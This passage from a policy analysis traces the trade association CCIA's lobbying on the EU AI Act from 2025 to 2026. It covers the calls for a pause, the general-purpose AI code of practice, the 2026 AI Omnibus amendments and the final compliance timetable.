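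The complaint about the compliance window was fair, because nine days is a short time to prepare a public summary of what went into a large model. But the Act already had a grace period in effect. IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025) explains that the AI Office could enforce the rules only from August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones. The code is also voluntary, and if it had failed, the Commission could have issued common rules instead. A postponement would have removed a legal duty that companies could not yet be fined for neglecting. Some companies would still have valued that, since few want to break the law even when there is no fine, but the case for postponement was much weaker here than for high-risk systems.

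Friedlaender's line about the brake does not fit the argument from missing guidance very well. Finishing the rules would solve the problem of missing guidance, but if the rules are a brake, they would remain one even after every standard was published. De Champris's request in the same press release to "pause and simplify" suggests that CCIA wanted both more time and a lighter law. Its consultation response had already asked for substantive changes, such as narrower rules on software that detects emotions.

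### Others who wanted a delay

Others had called for a pause before CCIA did, and some asked for more. Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, had put the idea to EU ministers three weeks earlier. The Council of the EU's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025), a Polish summary of proposals from companies and associations, includes postponing laws when "compliance tools like standards are not available". This is close to CCIA's wording, but the Polish version ties postponement to the availability of tools and contains no general complaint about the Act.

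At the ministers' meeting on 6 June, the Czech deputy industry minister went further and suggested a two-year delay for everything not yet in force. Andrews reports that Spain's minister opposed stopping any clock and preferred "synchronizing our clocks". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said she would not rule out postponing some parts if standards and guidelines were late.

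The US Chamber of Commerce supported Poland on the same day. Writing for the Chamber, Helzer and Torres (2025) argued that "the problem isn't just timing, it's substance" and complained that the Act penalised American developers. They were more open than CCIA about wanting a different law, and a government that only wanted the standards finished first could not easily adopt their argument.

On 3 July the EU AI Champions Initiative published a letter from European chief executives that was harder to dismiss as American lobbying. The signatories, who included the heads of Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year "clock-stop" for both high-risk systems and GPAI models. Daniel Abbou signed for the European AI Forum, whose vice president had welcomed the 2023 deal. A start-up association can like the law's provisions for small firms and still want more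 time. By 2025 CCIA could cite European companies, including AI developers, that shared its main demand. Friedlaender had talked about this kind of alliance when he took the job, although General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, led the initiative, and nothing in the letter suggests that CCIA organised it.

### The Commission's refusal

The European Commission answered the next day at its *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), where its spokesman Thomas Regnier ruled out any pause or grace period: "There is no stop the clock." He said Parliament and the Council had set the deadlines in law and the Commission's job was to enforce them. He offered help within those limits, including a service desk for companies and talks about when signatories would start applying the code of practice.

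Regnier's reason explains why the Commission could not suspend the Act by itself, but not why it would not propose an amendment, a possibility Virkkunen had left open a month earlier. When a journalist asked about her more recent remark that a decision on stopping the clock would come within weeks, Regnier said he would confirm whatever she had said. He also said that the standards mattered "especially and essentially" for the high-risk rules, a distinction that CCIA's press release had blurred.

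The GPAI duties began on schedule on 2 August 2025. The better-supported of CCIA's two requests, a delay to the high-risk duties, eventually succeeded when lawmakers postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

### The code of practice

CCIA was not pleased with the code it had been waiting for. Thirteen independent experts had written it over several drafts, with comments from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other interested parties. The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all providers of GPAI models, and a chapter on safety and security for the few providers whose models pose systemic risk.

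In CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), its response of 10 July, all the criticism comes from de Champris, and Friedlaender does not appear. De Champris called the safety measures "overly prescriptive and disproportionate" and gave as his example external evaluations, which are tests of a model by people outside the company that developed it. CCIA had already raised this objection in May, when it signed a joint industry statement, EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action*, which criticised the "mandatory involvement of third parties in risk assessments" in an earlier draft.

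De Champris did not explain why external evaluation would be disproportionate. A developer might reasonably worry about trade secrets, release delays, or a shortage of qualified testers. But a company that alone judges whether its model is safe enough to sell has an interest in finding that it is, and this part of the code applies only to the most advanced models. The objection is hard to weigh without a proposal for a lighter form of outside checking.

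He was more specific about the copyright provisions, which he said had become worse in the final draft. He objected to a complaints system, requirements for search engines, and "vague processes" for developing new ways for rights holders to opt out, all of which he thought went beyond the Act. The search engine provisions matter far more to Google than to most other CCIA members. Signatories also promise not to bypass paywalls when collecting data and to keep their web crawlers away from sites known for piracy.

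In a statement quoted by Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brando Benifei said that the companies behind the models had won "important concessions" and so had no good reason to ignore the code. Benifei, an Italian MEP, had helped negotiate the Act and was one of the people Friedlaender wrote to in 2023. He, Voss and three other MEPs also complained that late changes had removed elements of public transparency and weakened the rules on assessing risks. They said most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted on the changes.

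The two sides disagreed less about the facts than their statements suggest. De Champris conceded that the safety chapter was now more streamlined, which is roughly what the MEPs objected to. Benifei said that Parliament had secured important copyright protections, and de Champris disliked the copyright chapter largely because of them. The providers seem to have gained ground on safety and lost some on copyright.

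### Which members signed

De Champris also claimed that signatories would be "at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories". But the Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

CCIA's largest members reached different conclusions:

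- **Amazon and Google** signed the whole code. Google's parent company said it remained concerned that the Act and the code could slow down AI in Europe, according to Kroet (2025), in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*.
- **Meta** declined, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". It still has to obey the Act and must show by other means that it does.
- **Apple** is not among the signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which is not the same as a public refusal.

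The AI developer xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Its link to CCIA is looser. Brussels Signal's *Not so smart* (2024) named X, the social network that carries xAI's chatbot Grok, among the association's backers, but that does not make xAI a member.

The signatures count against de Champris's claim, though not decisively. Amazon and Google could weigh the costs themselves and chose to sign, but a company may also sign to stay on good terms with its regulator, and Bertuzzi notes that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American firms to sign. Tellingly, xAI accepted the chapter with the external evaluations and rejected the one on copyright. CCIA's statement criticises the code without advising anyone to refuse it, which is probably as far as an association could go when Google had signed and Meta had refused.

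### Severe risks from AI

The safety chapter exists because some lawmakers and researchers think the most advanced models could cause harm on a very large scale. Friedlaender does not discuss AI-assisted weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI systems in his October 2023 letter, his December 2023 reaction or his June 2025 call for a pause. He may have discussed them at events or in private meetings.

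Friedlaender's clearest acknowledgement that AI could do great harm is in the letter, where he wrote that "a small company can cause huge damage" and argued that big companies already have their own reasons to take care. He wrote that safety requirements should apply to everyone, but he was arguing against extra duties for the biggest developers. Large companies do have reputations to protect and more to lose in court. They also compete to release models first, and if a model caused a disaster, most of the loss would fall on other people. The letter does not address that problem, which is the usual reason for regulating dangerous products even when their makers are careful.

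## The 2026 amendments to the AI Act

In July 2025 the Commission ruled out a pause in the AI Act, but on 19 November it proposed one in the AI Omnibus. The proposal would postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems, loosen several other rules and give the AI Office more to supervise. It came with the Digital Omnibus, which deals mainly with data protection and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025), the aim is to cut administrative burdens by at least 25% by the end of 2029, and by 35% for small and medium-sized companies.

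Under the proposal, the start date for the high-risk duties would depend on when the Commission decided that the standards and guidance were ready. The duties would begin six months after that decision for listed fields such as hiring, and 12 months after it for regulated products such as medical devices. Without a decision, they would begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for products, 16 and 12 months later than the original dates.

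CCIA Europe liked the delay more than the mechanism. In *Digital Omnibus* (2025), an unsigned text published the same day, it warned that an early decision could leave companies only six to 12 months to comply. It also regretted that the Commission had neither raised the computing threshold for models with systemic risk nor changed wording that extends the Act's copyright provisions beyond the EU. The quotations in the text came from Friedlaender's deputy, Alexandre Roure, who called the package "a promising first step".

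In a CCIA statement on 4 December, the day before national ministers discussed the package, Friedlaender called the Commission's Omnibus "a modest first step" and said that "far more simplification is still needed". On the AI Act he mostly asked for speed, saying that the AI Omnibus "can only be meaningful if adopted swiftly" and that the "crucial delay of up to 16 months" should be in place well before August 2026. Two years earlier he had complained that the Act's negotiators put speed before quality. He now had reason to want speed, since a delay agreed after August would have come too late for companies that already had to comply.

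### The eight recommendations

CCIA Europe set out its detailed requests in an unsigned position paper, *Simplifying AI rules for a competitive Europe*, published in January 2026. It called the Commission's two latest possible start dates "appropriate" and asked lawmakers to make them fixed, so that the Commission could not bring them forward. It described the proposed mechanism as "complex and arbitrary", although CCIA's own call for a pause in June 2025 had also tied the start date to the standards. CCIA had a fair point about the six months, but fixed dates carry the risk that the duties will begin before the standards are ready.

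The second request concerned AI-generated content. The Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output so that software can detect it, and requires companies that publish deepfakes to label them. CCIA wanted a 12-month grace period for both duties, covering new and existing systems, because the code of practice explaining the duties would appear only shortly before they took effect in August 2026. It also wanted to delay the duty to mark text until effective techniques existed, and to exempt computer code because it saw a risk to the code's "integrity and functionality".

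Three recommendations dealt with enforcement. The Commission had proposed that the AI Office supervise AI systems built on their provider's own GPAI model, as well as AI inside very large online platforms. The Commission would also carry out any outside checks these systems needed before sale. CCIA welcomed the single supervisor but wanted to let providers choose a different assessor, to avoid "deadlocks". It also wanted national authorities to recognise one another's decisions and regulators to have a legal mandate to promote innovation. It did not explain how a regulator should weigh that mandate against safety.

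In the rest of the paper, CCIA argued for lighter duties. It asked lawmakers to keep the Commission's changes on AI literacy and on using sensitive data to correct bias, to remove overlaps with other laws, and to give companies of every size the simpler paperwork and lower fines meant for smaller ones. On the last point, it argued that the risk from a system "is not determined by the size of its provider", much as Friedlaender had in his 2023 letter on foundation models. The argument is weaker here. Small firms get simpler paperwork because fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on them, not because their systems are safer. Giving every company the same relief would simply lower the standard for all of them.

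### What lawmakers agreed

Parliament and the Council soon agreed on fixed dates. In its March 2026 statement *AI Omnibus*, CCIA Europe welcomed this and repeated the request for a 12-month grace period on marking and labelling. Negotiators had hoped to finish in late April but disagreed over products covered by EU safety law, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached a deal early on 7 May. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the text on 16 June, and the Council followed on 29 June. The EU published it on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

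The table compares CCIA's main requests with the proposal and the final law. The last row covers registration, which the January paper does not mention but CCIA complained about in May.

| CCIA's request | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates for high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest | The same dates, now fixed |
| 12 months' grace for marking and labelling AI-generated content, for all systems | Six months, only for marking by existing systems | Four months, only for marking by existing systems |
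| Providers choose their conformity assessor | The Commission carries out the assessment | The Commission delegates the work to independent assessors; providers get no right to choose |
| National authorities recognise one another's decisions | Closer cooperation only | Closer cooperation only |
| An innovation mandate for regulators | Not included | Not included |
| No general AI literacy duty for companies | Duty moves to the Commission and governments | Companies must support staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any level of it |
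| Sensitive data may be used to correct bias in any AI system | Allowed | Allowed where strictly necessary, with safeguards |
| Fewer overlaps with privacy and cybersecurity law | Few changes | Companies may reuse parts of privacy assessments; existing cybersecurity link restated |
| No marking of text until it is technically feasible; code exempt | Not included | Not included |
| Simpler rules for companies of every size | Extended only to "small mid-caps", which have just outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized company | The same |
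| No registration of systems in listed fields that providers judge not high-risk | Registration abolished | Registration kept, with a shorter form |

CCIA got all the dates it wanted and most of what it wanted on bias. Companies can now use data such as a person's ethnicity or health to find bias in any AI system, but only if other data would not be enough, and they must delete it afterwards. On marking, literacy and registration, lawmakers took positions further from CCIA's than the Commission had.

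Some of the gains are smaller than they look. Under the cybersecurity clause, a system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for connected products, also meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained that rule. Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", a change CCIA's paper had not requested. The definition now excludes AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient, unless its failure would endanger people.

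CCIA's warning about marking text is now partly out of date. By August 2026 the AI developer Anthropic had explained how it watermarks text, and Google appeared to be doing something similar with its Gemini model, according to Masnick and Weiss-Blatt's coverage of the Act in Techdirt. The developer makes the model slightly more likely to choose certain words, which leaves a statistical pattern in the text. At least some large developers can therefore mark text, though the watermark may not survive editing. CCIA's objection about code is stronger, because a small change can stop a program from working.

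### Why CCIA called the delay "the bare minimum"

CCIA Europe's *AI Omnibus* statement of 7 May welcomed the postponement but called it "the bare minimum", because the standards that companies needed were still missing. The association had also wanted simpler duties, and it complained that negotiators had rejected simplifications the Commission had proposed, such as ending registration. De Champris said it was disappointing to see so much effort "yield so few results". The statement does not quote Friedlaender.

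The result was better for CCIA than its statement suggests, because the association had made the dates its first request and Friedlaender had called the delay "crucial". The delay does not simplify the rules, since most of the high-risk duties will still be the ones lawmakers passed in 2024 when they begin.

The delay also benefits some companies for more than 16 months. The final law keeps a clause that exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

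CCIA also overstated the problem with marking. It said developers and deployers would have "almost no time to comply by 2 August", but the final law gave providers of existing generative systems until 2 December to mark their output. The complaint was fair for new systems and for deepfake labelling, which got no extra time, and the code of practice and guidelines were still unfinished in May.

### How much did CCIA influence the result?

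The January paper cannot have led to the new dates, because the Commission had proposed both two months earlier. If CCIA influenced them, it did so before that proposal, through its call for a pause and its submissions to the Commission. The paper could have helped to make the dates fixed, which was the main change in CCIA's favour after January. But any company planning its compliance would have wanted the same certainty, and lawmakers gave legal certainty as a reason for the change.

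Many others wanted a delay. *AI omnibus* (2026), by the technology association DIGITALEUROPE, argued that standards would not be ready and that several member states were still setting up their enforcement authorities. DIGITALEUROPE wanted to pass the delay separately to give lawmakers time to reconsider the substance, whereas CCIA suggested a split only if talks dragged on. DIGITALEUROPE's support is not entirely independent evidence, since the largest technology companies belong to both associations.

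Daniel Abbou, president of the European AI Forum, an entrepreneurs' association, said the Commission was responding to a "long-standing demand". BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, made a similar claim for European business owners in general in its statement *Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025), and denied that the Commission was "yielding to external pressure". The French and German governments also backed the push for simpler digital rules, according to the headline of Euronews' *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (2025).

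Pressure from Washington is another possible cause. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that the Trump administration had used trade talks to press the Commission to drop rules it considered too hard on American companies. The result would look much the same whether the Commission gave way to Washington or to CCIA.

Other industries also seem to have influenced the final talks. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have amended the AI Act and a law on civil aviation. The final law also amends a law on machinery, and moves AI in machines out of the AI Act's direct high-risk regime. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. DIGITALEUROPE had asked for machinery to be treated this way, which CCIA had not requested in its paper.

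### The "Article by article" study

Agence Europe's *Two European NGOs denounce stranglehold of US giants behind digital simplification ‘omnibus’* dates the strongest accusation of industry influence to 14 January 2026. It came in *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), in which the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the wording of eight changes proposed by the Commission, five to privacy law and three to the AI Act, with the positions of technology companies and their associations. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), a summary by another campaign group, counts seven close matches. The exception is presumably the rule on automated decisions, where, according to the study, lobbying by insurers was probably decisive.

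The study quotes CCIA's demands three times. In two of the quotations, both about privacy law, CCIA asks for "legitimate interest" to be a legal basis for training AI and complains about overlapping definitions of automated decision-making. In the third, it says the "first priority" should be to delay the AI Act until at least 12 months after the relevant guidance or standards become available. The study quotes different lobbyists on the other two changes to the AI Act: DIGITALEUROPE and Dot Europe on registration, and Google and the Information Technology Industry Council on bias data.

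Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also say that technology lobbyists are already calling for further deregulation of the AI Act, and link to the December press release that quotes Friedlaender. The press release is weak support for this claim because his demand for "far more simplification" was about digital rules in general, and on the AI Act he asked for quick adoption.

The textual evidence is strongest on registration. Dot Europe had asked that providers who could justify treating a system as low-risk "should not be required to register" it, and the Commission proposed deleting the paragraph that required them to do so. Such a specific match is unlikely to be a coincidence, although the European AI Forum also claimed easier registration as one of its demands. The match on delay is looser. CCIA had asked for at least 12 months after the standards were ready, while the Commission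 proposed six months for the listed fields and a final date, which CCIA's quoted demand did not include.

Similar wording shows that the Commission proposed something an industry group wanted, but not that the group caused the proposal, because both may have been responding to the same problem, in this case late standards. The study also starts from changes the Commission made and looks for lobbyists who had asked for them, so it does not count requests the Commission turned down, such as CCIA's higher computing threshold. Meeting minutes, successive drafts, or a change that only CCIA had requested would be better evidence of influence.

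CCIA probably added to the pressure for a delay, but the missing standards would have made a delay hard to avoid even without its lobbying. Its influence after January looks small because lawmakers rejected most of what it asked for beyond the Commission's proposal, including the 12-month grace period, the innovation mandate and relief for large companies.

### The case against delay

Six days before the Commission published the changes, 127 civil society organisations warned in an open letter that they would be the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history, according to The Next Web's *Europe is dismantling its own rulebook to compete with America*.

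Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argue that the delay lets companies release risky systems for more than a year "without any safeguards", and gives lobbyists time to weaken the law further. They also cite a warning from the Center for Democracy and Technology that the delay would make the Act's bans harder to apply, for example to some uses of facial recognition. They object that a company can judge its own system not to be high-risk, and that the public could not check that judgment if the company no longer had to register the system.

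"Without any safeguards" is too strong, because privacy and product safety law still apply, as do the AI Act's bans, whose dates did not change. But people screened by high-risk systems will wait longer for the new protections, especially if the system is exempt because it was already on the market. The groups' argument about registration is not exaggerated in this way, and lawmakers evidently found it persuasive enough to keep the requirement.

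The Commission defended the package as a way to reduce paperwork and make Europe more competitive. The final law justifies the delay more narrowly, on the grounds that standards and national enforcement authorities were late, which would have raised compliance costs too far. This is a good reason to postpone the duties, since authorities that do not yet exist cannot enforce them. But the delay is harder to reconcile with the law's stated aim of simplifying "without reducing the level of protection", because people will be less protected from systems launched during the delay than lawmakers promised in 2024.

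### The timetable in December 2026

Most of the Act now applies, apart from the high-risk duties. The latest changes came on 2 December, when the grace period for marking AI-generated content ended and a new ban began. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) describes the ban, which covers AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented, as well as child sexual abuse material. A general-purpose image generator violates the ban if it can readily produce such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that violations can bring the Act's highest fines, while failing to mark content carries a lower maximum fine.

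| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| Since 2 February 2025 | The original bans; the AI literacy duty, in its softer form since July 2026 |
| Since 2 August 2025 | Duties for new GPAI models |
| Since 2 August 2026 | Labelling of deepfakes; marking by new generative systems; the Commission's power to fine GPAI providers |
| Since 2 December 2026 | Marking by older generative systems; the ban on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material |
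| From 2 August 2027 | GPAI duties for models on the market before August 2025 |
| From 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties in the listed fields |
| From 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for regulated products; equivalent rules for machinery |
| By 2 August 2030 | Compliance of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on how the high-risk rules fit with existing product law. If the technical standards are still missing that December, postponing the rules again would require another amending law.
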